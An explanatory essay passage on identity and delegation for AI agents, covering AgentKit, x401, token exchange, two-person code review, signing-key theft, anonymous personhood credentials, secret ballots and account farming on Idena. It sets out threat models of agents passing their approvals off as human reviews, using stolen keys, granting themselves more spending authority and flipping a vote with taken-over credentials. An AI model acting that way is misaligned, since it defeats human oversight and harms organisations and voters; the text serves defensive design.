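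This can happen without malice. CrowdStrike warns that without a standard way to record the agent, the user and their relationship, systems will expect the information in different places, misread it or ignore it. An issuer that doesn't recognise the actor entry could fail to copy it.

Treating unlabelled actors as not human stops an agent from hiding its own label, but it doesn't help here because the new token has the type `user`, which is correct for Ana. The release system can't tell whether the actor entry is missing because Ana acted directly or because an issuer dropped it.

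The company can require its issuers to refuse any token exchange that would lose the actor's identity. For approvals, it can ignore what the token implies about who acted and require a signature from Ana's own passkey over the exact version of the change, because token exchange can't create that signature.

### What AgentKit tells a website

World, the company behind the iris-based World ID, launched a test version of AgentKit in March 2026 with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. AgentKit lets people connect their World ID to their AI agents. World said it built AgentKit because "the missing piece is uniqueness", according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. On Moltbook, a social site for agents, a few people had used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens and distort the site's measures of popularity.

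Charging agents for access doesn't fully solve this problem. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* points out that one operator can run many agents that each pay, so payments don't reveal how many people are behind the traffic. AgentKit works with x402, a protocol agents use to make small payments to websites. One person can still run many agents with AgentKit, but a website can see that they belong to the same person. The website can ask for payment, proof of a human or both.

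Exa's *World AgentKit* explains how a search service for AI agents uses it:

1. Ana verifies herself in World's app and registers her agent's wallet, a key pair used on blockchains, in a register called AgentBook. She does this once.
2. The agent requests a search without an account. Exa replies with a price and a fresh challenge.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet key.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous `humanId`.
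5. If that `humanId` has free requests left this month, Exa runs the search. Otherwise, the agent has to pay.

Each person gets 100 free searches a month, shared by all their agents. If Ana ran 50 agents, they would still share 100 free searches, whereas a limit of 100 per agent would give them 5,000.

World tested the same idea in June 2026 by offering 500 hats through a shop that agents could use. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, the agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Each verified person could get only one hat, however many agents they created.

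These are good uses of AgentKit, because a shop that wants to give each customer one hat doesn't need the customer present when the agent orders it. But Ana takes part only in step 1 of the process at Exa, and the agent can complete the other steps months later while she is asleep. A valid result shows that a verified person once registered the wallet and that something with access to its key signed the request. It doesn't show that she knows about the request.

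AgentKit also protects privacy less than a personhood credential with a separate nullifier for each service. If Ana's agent uses the same wallet at two services, both see the same address and can link its visits, although neither learns her name from the address.

### Why "human-backed" doesn't mean "human"

A person can delegate authority to an agent, but this doesn't make the agent human. Some descriptions of AgentKit don't clearly distinguish the agent from the person behind it. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, correctly tells developers that AgentKit proves a real human is behind an agent, but then writes on the same page that "agents prove humanity without revealing who the human is". Biometric Update's report on the launch says that people who have proven they are human can "designate that humanity to an AI agent".

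In The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, made a better comparison by likening the mechanism to a power of attorney. Someone with Ana's power of attorney may sign a contract for her, but that doesn't mean she has read it.

Counting an agent's approval as a review by the person behind it would undo the two-person rule. Suppose the release system counts each different `humanId` as one human reviewer. Ana's agent and Ben's agent both approve change 813. AgentKit correctly links the approvals to two different verified people, so the release system ships the code, although neither Ana nor Ben has opened it.

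World's products now separate these facts. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) lists a Proof of Human, which shows that someone is a unique person, a Proof of Presence, which relies on a quick phone check, and a Proof of Attributes for details such as age or nationality. World also offers banks two services, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*. World ID for Zoom confirms that a video call participant is the person who enrolled, while World ID for Agents passes on proofs from the user who delegated a task. A bank that needs a manager to personally approve a large transfer should accept only the kind of evidence that the Zoom service provides.

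### Payment mandates and x401

A related question for payments is whether the buyer was present for the purchase or had left instructions beforehand. CrowdStrike distinguishes interactive use of an agent, where the user is available to give consent, from offline use, where the user starts a task and is then unavailable until it ends. In both cases the user can sign a mandate stating what the agent may do, but the two mandates are evidence of different things.

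If Ana is present, she can sign "pay Example Hosting €480 for one server", which means she has agreed to both the seller and the price. If she is about to board a train, she can sign "spend up to €500 on one server by Friday", and the agent will choose the seller. Both signatures are valid, and a shop can reasonably accept either. For the advance mandate, the shop should check the price, product and date against her limits. If the purchase is recorded only as "authorised by Ana", someone reading the record can't tell that the agent chose the seller.

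A review can't work like the advance mandate. Ana could sign "approve change 813 if the tests pass" before leaving, but she would be agreeing to a rule for handling code she hasn't read. SLSA's strictest level requires two people to agree to the change itself.

Several agent protocols now divide this work. Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that x402 handles payment, while AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) and Verifiable Intent record a buyer's instructions and approvals. The identity company Proof launched x401 in June 2026 to add proof of who or what an agent represents. A website can request a fact, such as age, membership, authority to sign for a company or "proof of humanness". The agent responds with a credential and an authorisation, and the website checks the issuer, the fact, the scope and the action.

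x401 binds identity and authorisation into one proof, so showing that an agent represents Ana isn't enough, and a website can still refuse a purchase that she didn't authorise. But "proof of humanness" invites the same mistake as "human-backed". When an agent presents it, the proof is about the person the agent represents, and the party making the request is still an AI. Proof's own platform can also check a person's biometrics again and tie their verified identity to one particular transaction. That is closer to what a human-only decision needs, provided that the person makes the signature on a device that the agent can't operate.

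### People who lend or rent out their credentials

Ana might instead deceive people deliberately, by unlocking her security key whenever her agent prompts her so that its reviews pass as hers. Dana, the volunteer with an anonymous personhood credential, might rent it to a stranger whose agents would then post as a verified person. Neither case involves theft, and the holder has no reason to report a problem.

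The most direct deterrent to lending an ID is that the lender can lose something they want to keep. If a stranger uses Dana's World ID to get free searches or a hat, that uses up Dana's share. Websites can also ban the person behind an agent that misbehaves. *zkagent*, a login tool for agents planned by the developer hamr0, would turn a passport scan into one anonymous tag per website. A website that banned the tag would also ban every agent behind it. The design assumes that the holder has no second passport with which to register again, but dual nationals can have two.

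Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity also rely on consequences in their Trusted Agent Delegation proposal of November 2026. It lets a website choose how much it needs to know about an agent's user:

- Nothing: the website can judge only the agent.
- Session: the website can link the requests in one session and block that session alone.
- Account: a stable identifier links a user's requests across sessions.
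- Unique: an identifier from a third party, such as a government ID or World ID, stays the same everywhere.

When a website reports an abusive user, the company that operates the agent has to act against that user. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare plans to require evidence that the company does so before it marks an agent or operator as verified. A permanent identifier makes a ban much harder to escape, but it raises the privacy concerns that personhood credentials try to avoid. If Dana's codes are unlinkable, a ban on one forum won't carry over to another, so she risks less by lending her credential.

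Whether such penalties work depends on what a person stands to lose. Ignoring morals, renting out a credential pays if the rent *w* exceeds the expected loss:

*w* > *p* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the value of what the person would then lose. To use invented figures, suppose Dana has a 5% chance of losing access that is worth €200 to her. Her expected loss is €10, so an offer of €20 is tempting. If Ana risks a job that she values at €50,000, the same 5% chance gives her an expected loss of €2,500. Employers can therefore deter lending much more easily than an open forum can, especially when the credential's owner never wanted to use the forum.

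Asking the enrolled person to authenticate again makes lending less convenient. World's Zoom service, for example, would stop a buyer who has Dana's account but not her face. If a service required a 30-second check for each action, Dana would have to spend more than eight hours in front of a camera to authorise 1,000 posts. Repeated checks protect well against large-scale abuse, but they do little when an agent needs one approval, since a willing lender can look into the camera once and let the agent do the rest.

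A signature check can't detect that kind of cooperation. Suppose Ana reads change 813 and signs "I approve this version". Now suppose she signs the same message without reading the change because her agent asked her to. Her device performs the same calculation in both cases, so the check can't distinguish the dishonest approval from the honest one. A stronger device could also require her fingerprint, face and location, but she can supply these willingly. To find out that she agreed to deceive the company, someone would need other evidence, such as a message offering to sell her approvals, a payment or a colleague's report.

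### When should a system accept a delegated act?

Refusing all delegated acts, though simple, would exclude useful and legitimate ones. Abu Dhabi's government service TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards before they expire, so people who may find forms difficult don't have to fill them in. In Ukraine, people can ask the Diia.AI chat service for an income certificate and receive it in their government account. Singapore has tested an agent that guided people through a mock application for social assistance. Requiring a human to carry out every step would make such services worse without making them noticeably safer.

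A ban could also make records less accurate. If a website rejects agents that identify themselves, people can still let an agent use their logged-in browser. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare similarly argues for giving agents more access, warning that users will otherwise turn to agents that don't follow the rules. Cloudflare has a business interest in this, but users do have an incentive to switch. South (2025), in *Position*, argues that authenticated delegation should be a priority in governing agents and should build on existing login systems, which would make it easier to offer agents a way to identify themselves.

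A system can accept a delegated act if the decision depends on what a person wants or is entitled to, and the person can state this in advance. It should refuse the act if the decision is meant to obtain the person's own judgement at the time. High stakes are another reason to ask the person, and Eichholtzer recommends human confirmation for high-risk acts.

| Decision | Accept an agent's act? | Evidence to require |
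|---|---|---|
| Renew a disability card | Yes | A grant that names the person and the agent |
| Claim one hat per person | Yes | Proof that a unique person backs the agent |
| Buy a server within a budget | Yes | A signed mandate with limits |
| Comment on change 813 | Yes | A record that shows the agent as the author |
| Raise an agent's spending limit | No | Fresh confirmation by the owner |
| Give one of two human reviews | No | The reviewer's own signature over the exact version |

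The entry on spending limits follows Wang's protocol, which requires the owner to confirm changes to those limits biometrically. Without a rule like this, an agent could use its existing authority to give itself more.

People can still use AI for decisions they have to make themselves. Ana's agent can read change 813 aloud to her, point out risky lines or prepare the approval form, as long as she decides and signs on her own device. If a reviewer with a disability can't use a fingerprint reader, the company could accept a PIN. If they can't use the device at all, a colleague who knows them could confirm their decision in person and record having done so.

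## What happens when a key or an issuer is compromised?

A thief, unlike a borrower, uses a credential without its owner's consent, and the owner may not notice for weeks. The harm depends mostly on whose key was stolen. An agent with one person's key can pose as that person, while an agent with the key an issuer uses to sign its claims can pose as anyone, including people who don't exist.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can produce | False humans |
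|---|---|---|
| One person's key | Approvals in that person's name | One |
| An account that registers programs with the issuer | Agents with the wrong type in their tokens | None directly |
| An issuer's signing key | Credentials for real or invented people | Any number |

A thief with Ben's key counts as only one reviewer, however many approvals they sign, because the release system counts people. That is still enough to release a change if Ana has already approved it. Thieves also steal individual keys in bulk. Ganesan cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages gathered 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If Ana and Ben had both installed such a package and kept their keys as ordinary files, the thief could have supplied both approvals.

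Administrators use a registration account to tell the issuer what each program is. Someone who takes over this account could register an agent as an ordinary browser app, and the issuer would sign that false type into all of the agent's tokens. The release system could then no longer recognise the program as an agent when it acts through Ben's login, though the agent would gain no authority to approve anything.

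An attacker who has the issuer's signing key can sign "Carla is human", and the same for 10,000 more names, without having to fool anyone at enrolment. An attacker inside the issuer can also revoke real people's credentials. EthSystems lists mass revocation and false revocation lists among the ways an issuer can turn against the people it serves. In a close ballot, cancelling 1,000 real members' credentials could matter as much as adding 1,000 fake ones.

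### Why the signature check still succeeds

The check Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *σ*) doesn't depend on who computed the signature, so a stolen copy of Ben's key works as well as the original. A zero-knowledge proof made with Dana's stolen secret also passes verification. A thief who has an issuer's key can sign false claims with valid signatures.

A longer key or a newer algorithm therefore wouldn't help. The verifier needs information from outside the formula, such as whether the issuer has any record of signing the claim. Some designs don't address this problem. Zhou's and Ganesan's threat models both exclude a compromised issuer, which in a company's login system is the identity provider.

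### The Microsoft key stolen before 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own login tokens and read the email of senior US officials. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The official account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

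Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens, the service accepted tokens signed with it for government and business users too.

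A system that records actor types could make the same mistake by accepting a claim from a key that should not be trusted to make it. The software company could reduce this risk by signing everyday tokens with one key and enrolment claims that someone is human with another, and by having the release system accept human status only from the second key. New reviewers rarely join, so the second key could stay offline most of the time.

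The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June. The next day, one of the department's own alert rules also flagged suspicious activity. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, but by March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but it didn't publish a correction until March 2024.

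The intruders in this case wanted to read email, and no human-only decision was at stake. But an agent with a key like this could have logged in as any of the officials. Action-bound passkeys would partly protect against this, because a forged token doesn't contain Ana's signature. The protection works only if the release system keeps its own list of reviewers' public keys. If it gets Ana's public key from the issuer instead, the thief can substitute their own.

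### Moltbook's exposed agents

Stealing individual keys can do as much damage as stealing an issuer's key if one database holds them all. On 31 January 2026, researchers told Moltbook, the social site for AI agents, that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained the access tokens of 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post, send messages and build a reputation as that agent.

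Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Because of the exposure, Wiz questions the integrity of the posts, votes and reputation scores from that period. Its timeline lists the database repairs but doesn't mention replacing the tokens. A token copied earlier would keep working until Moltbook cancelled it. Some private messages also contained keys for OpenAI's service, so the damage could have spread to accounts outside Moltbook.

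Even without the leak, people could post as agents on Moltbook, and nobody checked. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 each. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Wiz's Gal Nagli called the site "largely humans operating fleets of bots". A vote there would therefore not have shown the views of 1.5 million agents or 1.5 million people.

### How many false approvals can a thief get?

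The number of false approvals *N* has a simple upper bound:

*N* ≤ *r* × (*D* + *R*)

Here *r* is the highest number of false approvals that verifiers will accept per hour, *D* is the number of hours until someone detects the theft, and *R* is the number of hours from detection until every verifier rejects the key.

Suppose an agent with Ben's key can approve four changes an hour, the company notices after 72 hours, and canceling the key takes another three hours. The agent can approve at most 4 × 75 = 300 changes. Cutting the cancellation time to six minutes would only lower the limit to about 288, while noticing the theft after 24 hours, with cancellation still taking three hours, would lower it to 108. If the company still took the full 75 hours but let no reviewer approve more than five changes in any 24 hours, the limit would be 20, and Ben would rarely notice the rule. With an issuer's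 key, the rate can be much higher. An agent that invented 1,000 people an hour would have 75,000 after the same 75 hours.

Real delays can be much longer than 75 hours. In the Microsoft case, the first known access was on 15 May. The State Department noticed it 31 days later, and Microsoft disabled the key nine days after that, on 24 June. One false approval an hour over those 40 days would have added up to 960. The intrusion may have started earlier, because the May date relied on logs that Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days.

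A breach at the cloud company Vercel in 2026 took even longer to come to light. According to NHI Management Group, malware infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, which supplies AI tools, in February. Attackers reached Vercel with a stolen token that a Vercel employee had granted to Context.ai's app. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, but Trend Micro cites a customer's report of a leak warning nine days earlier.

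### Hardware, short lifetimes and revocation

Secure hardware that never releases a private key prevents a thief from copying the key. An intruder on an issuer's servers may still be able to use the hardware to sign false claims, but only until the issuer removes the intruder, whereas someone with a copy of the key can go on signing elsewhere.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company moved its token-signing keys into protected hardware in 2024 and now replaces them automatically. A later Microsoft progress page adds that about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, the company's login service for organisations, run in a protected computing environment. Nearly all changes to Microsoft's production code include a check that a person is present.

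Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. If it expires after an hour, the thief has at most an hour to use it. A thief with the signing key can keep making new tokens, so the issuer also has to replace the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests doing this automatically and often, for example every month. Microsoft's outage shows why an organisation might be tempted to put off replacing keys.

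Revocation cancels a key before it expires. A signature from a revoked key still passes the mathematical check, so the verifier has to look up the key's status separately. Ganesan's design can also detect some copied keys. Each signature from an agent's key includes a counter that must rise, so if the original key and a copy are both in use, the counter will eventually repeat or fall, and the service then revokes the key.

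Revoking an issuer's key causes much more disruption, because it cancels every legitimate credential signed with that key along with the fakes. The software company could issue new credentials to its staff within a day or two. An association that had to do this the day before a ballot might leave 10,000 members unable to vote.

### Keeping a record of every credential

An issuer can detect credentials forged with a stolen key if it records each credential in a database when it signs it. Google does this for many of its tokens, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and checks the record when someone presents a token. A thief who has the signing key but can't write to the database can't forge a token that passes this check. The method doesn't work for outside services that can't consult the database, and it wouldn't suit Dana's personhood credential well, because the issuer would learn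 every place where she used it.

A public log lets outsiders do some of the checking. Web browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates, through a system called Certificate Transparency. The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree is:

root = *H*(*H*(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ *H*(*c* ‖ *d*))

To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), and the verifier recomputes the root. With a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. If the release system accepts only logged credentials, a thief has to record every forged credential in the log, where the issuer can find it.

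The log helps only if someone checks it, and it can't show whether an entry is true. A dishonest operator might also show different versions to different people, so verifiers need to compare the roots they receive. For personhood credentials, the log could hold only the commitments, which don't identify anyone, and auditors could still compare totals. If enrolment offices saw 400 people on a day when the log gained 5,000 entries, something is wrong, though the log can't show which entries are false.

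### Requiring two issuers out of three

If a verifier accepts a credential from any one of several issuers, adding issuers increases the risk of forgery. If each of three issuers has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. SpruceID, an identity company that supports an open network of issuers, argues that restricting issuance to a few trusted organisations creates a single point of failure. More issuers do protect people from one that closes or abuses its power, but they protect a vote from forged credentials only if verifiers require more than one issuer to confirm that a voter is human.

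Suppose the association requires credentials from two of the three. If failures are independent and *p* = 0.02, the chance that at least two fail is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.0004 × 0.98 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.12%

This is about 17 times better than relying on one issuer. But the three issuers may use the same cloud provider, the same software or the same passport database. Let *s* be the probability that one shared cause compromises all three. To keep each issuer's total risk at 2%, its chance of failing separately when there is no shared failure has to be *q* = (0.02 − *s*)/(1 − *s*). The chance that at least two fail is then:

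*s* + (1 − *s*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

| Chance of a shared failure | Chance that at least two issuers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% |
| 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 2% | 2.00% |

If a quarter of each issuer's risk is shared, the result is nearly five times what it would be if the risks were independent. If all of it is shared, the second issuer adds no protection. An association choosing issuers should check what they have in common before checking how secure each one is. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that all of a provider's services check tokens with the same software library. That makes sense within one company, but if three issuers all depended on that library, one flaw could compromise them all at once.

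The two credentials also have to contain the same secret, or an attacker could pair a forged credential from one issuer with a stolen one from another. Even then, attackers who control only one issuer, A, can double the votes of willing real people, though they can't create fictitious voters. Suppose Dana enrols with B under one secret and with C under another, and A signs for both secrets. Two issuers have then signed for each secret, so Dana counts as two people. She can't count as three, because B and C each enrol her only once.

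Another approach, proposed by EthSystems, is to split an issuer's key into shares held by separate operators, so that a thief has to compromise several of them. This protects the key, but the operators will still jointly sign a false claim if they all rely on the same forged passport.

### Cancelling a credential that nobody can recognise

To revoke Dana's credential, somebody has to identify it, which an unlinkable credential is meant to prevent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* expects issuers to limit the harm from theft. The simplest method would be for Dana to publish her secret *s* so that everyone could reject it, but then anyone could compute PRF(*s*, "forum registration") to find her forum account, and do the same for the association's poll. A thief who has *s* can make these calculations too, so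 the theft exposes her past activity as well as letting the thief act as her in future.

Cryptography can reduce the conflict. The issuer can publish a short value that represents all valid credentials, and Dana's phone can prove that hers is still included without revealing which one. When the issuer cancels a credential, the value changes and other people's phones have to update their proofs. A phone that has been offline for months may have to process many updates before its owner can vote. This method also requires the issuer to know which commitment to remove.

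A forum can block a misused credential without knowing its owner. If it blocks the nullifier *N*ᵦ from context *b*, each later visitor proves in zero knowledge that PRF(*s*, *b*) ≠ *N*ᵦ for their own secret *s*. Dana learns that she is blocked without revealing who she is. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, a doctoral dissertation, presents a scalable blocklist called SNARKBlock and a broader system, zk-promises, that also handles reputation. If a thief caused the block by misusing her credential, Dana is blocked too and needs a new one.

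A new credential has a new secret and therefore a new nullifier in every context. If the thief has already voted in the association's poll, Dana's replacement would let her vote too, and one enrolment would produce two votes. The association could prevent this by accepting replacements only from the next poll, but Dana would then lose her vote in this one.

### Account recovery as an easier way in

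Suppose Ana loses her security key and phones the company's help desk, which registers a new one after asking for her date of birth. An agent that knows her date of birth can make the same call. The cost of impersonating Ana is then:

min(cost of defeating her key, cost of deceiving the help desk)

Better hardware raises only the first figure. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) notes that the hacking groups associated with Lapsus$ got into companies with fairly simple techniques, such as deceiving people and bypassing weaker forms of multifactor login. They didn't need to break strong cryptography where there was an easier way in.

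Anyone who can replace a reviewer's key is in effect an issuer. A help-desk employee who can reset every account has far greater reach than Ben, and so does an agent that takes over that employee's computer. Before replacing Ana's key, the company can require her to use a second key she registered earlier or to meet in person with someone who knows her. It can also notify her old devices and wait two days before letting the new key approve releases. The delay will frustrate some people, but Ana's colleagues can review code in the meantime. A voter who loses a phone on polling day can't wait two days, so an election needs another way for such people to vote.

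### Which past approvals still count?

Cancelling a key prevents new approvals but leaves the old ones in the record. If the company discovers on Friday that an agent had Ben's key, it has to decide what to do about everything Ben seems to have approved:

1. Set the period. It starts at the last time the company knows the key was safe and ends when the last verifier rejected it.
2. List every approval in that period that relied on the key. For an issuer's key, this includes approvals by everyone the issuer vouched for with it.
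3. Look for separate evidence, such as Ben's own recollection, records from his device or the issuer's list of what it signed.
4. Discard the approvals that nobody can confirm, count again, and review any change that now has fewer than two reviewers.

The times must come from the release system's clock, because a thief could sign an approval with a cancelled key and date it before the cancellation. The record also needs protection. In Ganesan's design, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and an outside log regularly receives the latest hash, so nobody can delete an entry without being noticed.

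The first step, working out when the period of doubt began, is often the hardest. Microsoft never found out when it lost its key. The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore recommends keeping logs about a signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some valuable records. If the software company has no such logs, the cautious choice is to start the period on the day it created the key. That could mean reviewing years of changes again, so the company would probably begin with the code still in use.

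Dana's forum has a harder job, because it can't tell which accounts came from forged credentials. If the issuer kept a list of the commitments it accepted, it can publish a clean version. The forum can then ask each account to prove that its original nullifier came from a secret on the clean list, and suspend those that can't. Real people who left the forum years ago won't respond, so the forum must decide whether to keep counting old reviews from unresponsive accounts without knowing whether a person wrote them.

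## How can a vote be restricted to human beings?

An approval of change 812 names its reviewer because the company needs to know who approved it, but a secret ballot has to count each member once without showing how anyone voted. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If an agent has used Ben's key, the company can ask Ben which approvals are his, but an association can't ask its members to confirm their votes without learning how they voted.

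Voters can also be bribed or threatened, and whoever does this wants proof of the vote. A good voting system therefore stops members from proving how they voted, even if they want to, whereas a release system should make every approval easy to prove.

### Casting and counting a ballot

Suppose Dana's association asks its 10,000 members whether to sell its building. A personhood credential alone would let in anyone who is human, so the association also has to check membership. The framework by Choudhuri and colleagues allows a proof of personhood to include facts such as an institutional affiliation, so Dana could show that she is a member without giving her name. The ballot could then work like this:

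1. Roll: before voting opens, the association publishes a list of commitments (the hashed secrets from enrolment), one for each member whom an issuer has enrolled as a person.
2. Vote: Dana's phone encrypts 1 for yes or 0 for no, using a fresh random number *r*. Several officers each hold part of the decryption key, so none of them can read her vote alone.
3. Nullifier: the phone computes her one-time code for the context "building ballot".
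4. Proof: the phone adds the usual zero-knowledge proof that she is on the roll and that the code is hers, and also proves that the encrypted vote is 0 or 1. The proof also covers the encrypted vote, so nobody can attach it to a different one.
5. Ballot box: the system checks the proof, looks for the code among those already used, and publishes the ballot if the code is new.
6. Count: the system combines the encrypted votes, and the officers decrypt only the total.

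The last step is possible because some kinds of encryption allow addition without decryption:

Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*)

If 1,000 members vote and the decrypted total is 520, the result is 520 to 480 in favour of selling. Anyone can repeat the multiplication and check the proofs. Voters still have to trust the officers to keep ballots secret, since enough officers working together could decrypt an individual ballot.

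The ballot box ignores accounts, so an agent gains nothing by opening more of them.

| What the agent tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Votes from 1,000 new accounts with invented secrets | The secrets aren't on the roll (step 4) |
| Votes 1,000 times with one member's secret | Every ballot has the same nullifier (step 5) |
| Encrypts the number 1,000 as a single vote | The proof allows only 0 or 1 (step 4) |
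| Votes once with a secret taken from a member | None of the six steps |

### Reversing a vote of 520 to 480

An agent that wants the association to keep the building has to overcome a margin of 40. It can do this by adding 41 false voters, or by taking over the credentials of 21 people who would have voted yes, since each takeover removes a yes and adds a no.

| Attack | Credentials needed | Yes | No | Ballots |
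|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |
| False extra voters | 41 | 520 | 521 | 1,041 |
| Takeover of yes voters | 21 | 499 | 501 | 1,000 |
| Takeover of members who weren't going to vote | 41 | 520 | 521 | 1,041 |

For an even margin *m*, the two numbers are *m* + 1 and *m*/2 + 1. The agent may not know who plans to vote yes. If it takes over *k* voters at random, on average 52% of them will be yes voters and the margin will shrink by about 1.04*k*, so the agent needs to take over roughly 39 voters.

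The credential system stops the 41 false voters because no issuer enrolled them. An attacker with the issuer's key could enrol them, but that is a different failure. The system accepts the 21 stolen credentials because each secret belongs to an enrolled person and each nullifier is new, so every check passes. The turnout also looks normal when these credentials are used.

Members who don't vote are an easier target. The association has 9,000 of them, and the ballot box accepts votes cast with 41 of their credentials just as it would if the members had voted themselves. They are also less likely to notice, whereas a yes voter whose credential the agent has already used will get an error when she tries to vote, and 21 such complaints would alert the association.

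The association could then ask each complainant to prove that a used nullifier is theirs, remove that ballot and let them vote again. But a member who changed their mind could make the same complaint, and someone who sold their credential wouldn't complain. The association could also decide in advance to hold a second vote in person if the margin is very small. This would be expensive, but an agent that had taken over 21 credentials couldn't use them in a show of hands.

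### What coercion-resistant voting can do

Dana could easily sell her vote in the ballot described above, because the feature that lets her check her ballot also lets her prove to a buyer how she voted. Her encrypted vote is public, so if she gives the buyer the random number *r*, the buyer can encrypt "no" with it and see whether the result matches.

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) uses the term "receipt-freeness" for systems that prevent this. In one method, the voting server re-encrypts Dana's vote with a random number that she never learns. To assure her that it didn't change her vote, the server sends her a proof that "either the vote is unchanged, or I know Dana's private key." Dana knows that nobody else has her key, so the proof convinces her. But she could have used the key to make the proof herself, so it wouldn't convince a buyer or anyone else.

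Another protection is re-voting, in which only a member's last ballot counts. If someone makes Dana vote no while they watch, she can vote yes later. The system then has to hide which ballots share a nullifier. Otherwise, a bully who knew her code could look for a second ballot.

Both methods assume that Dana still controls her secret and the other person doesn't have it. An agent with a copy of the secret doesn't need a receipt, because it can cast the vote itself. Dana's own receipt also becomes unreliable, since anyone with her key could have forged it. With re-voting, whether Dana's ballot counts comes to depend on timing. If the last ballot counts, a program can vote in the final second before the poll closes, and if the association counts the first ballot instead, a program can vote the moment the poll opens.

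The association can let members cancel any online vote cast in their name by voting in person. Dana would bring her phone to a polling place to identify the ballot to remove. This works if the agent copied her secret, but not if the agent has the only copy. Requiring a new fingerprint scan tied to each ballot would stop an agent that has only the secret, though it wouldn't help a member forced to touch the sensor.

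Dana might also sell control of her key in advance. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how a voter could keep a key in protected hardware that can vote only as a buyer wants, and prove to the buyer that the key is restricted in this way. Cryptographers have responded with "proofs of complete knowledge", which show that someone can use a key without restriction. But Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that this may not be the person who enrolled. An agent with Dana's unrestricted key could pass the test.

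Deposits can discourage people from sharing keys. In MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), a voting design by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, each voter puts down a deposit that anyone with the voter's key can take, so a voter who sells the key risks losing the deposit. The Idena network used a similar safeguard, but operators got around it by paying people who never had much control over their keys.

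### How operators took over accounts on Idena

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of rewards paid in its own currency. To keep an account, people had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, in a test that everyone took at the same time every one to three weeks. A few unusually quick people could manage two or three accounts. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, no bots succeeded in creating accounts between the launch and May 2022.

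The network locked 20% of each account's rewards, and anyone with the account's key could withdraw this money, which closed the account. Buying an account was risky because the seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the money, so operators instead paid people to take the tests and held the keys themselves. In some cases the software hid the key, so participants may not have known they had one. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part.

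An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per test, which took up to half an hour including preparation. The researchers estimate median hourly wages of $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators worked. An operator could therefore pay low local wages and keep the rest of the account's earnings.

To measure the extent of this, Ohlhaver and colleagues combined blockchain records with community chats and private messages from operators. They examined by hand all 31 pools (groups of linked accounts) that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same time or one after another, and for rewards that flowed to the operator and didn't come back. They treated pools with financial ties to each other as one operator, which left 23 operators.

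By May 2022 these 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers didn't examine 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts.

The operators didn't gain a similar share of the votes, because Idena had changed its rules in March 2021. Until then, each account needed its own node, a program that helps run the blockchain. The new rule let a pool run one node for all its accounts, but the pool then had only one vote. For a pool of *a* accounts, the profit changed as follows:

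before: *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

after: *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

Here *c* is the reward for passing the test, *m* the reward for running a node, *t* the cost of taking the test and *n* the cost of the node. A pool saved (*a* − 1)*n* by registering openly, so large pools had a good reason to give up their votes.

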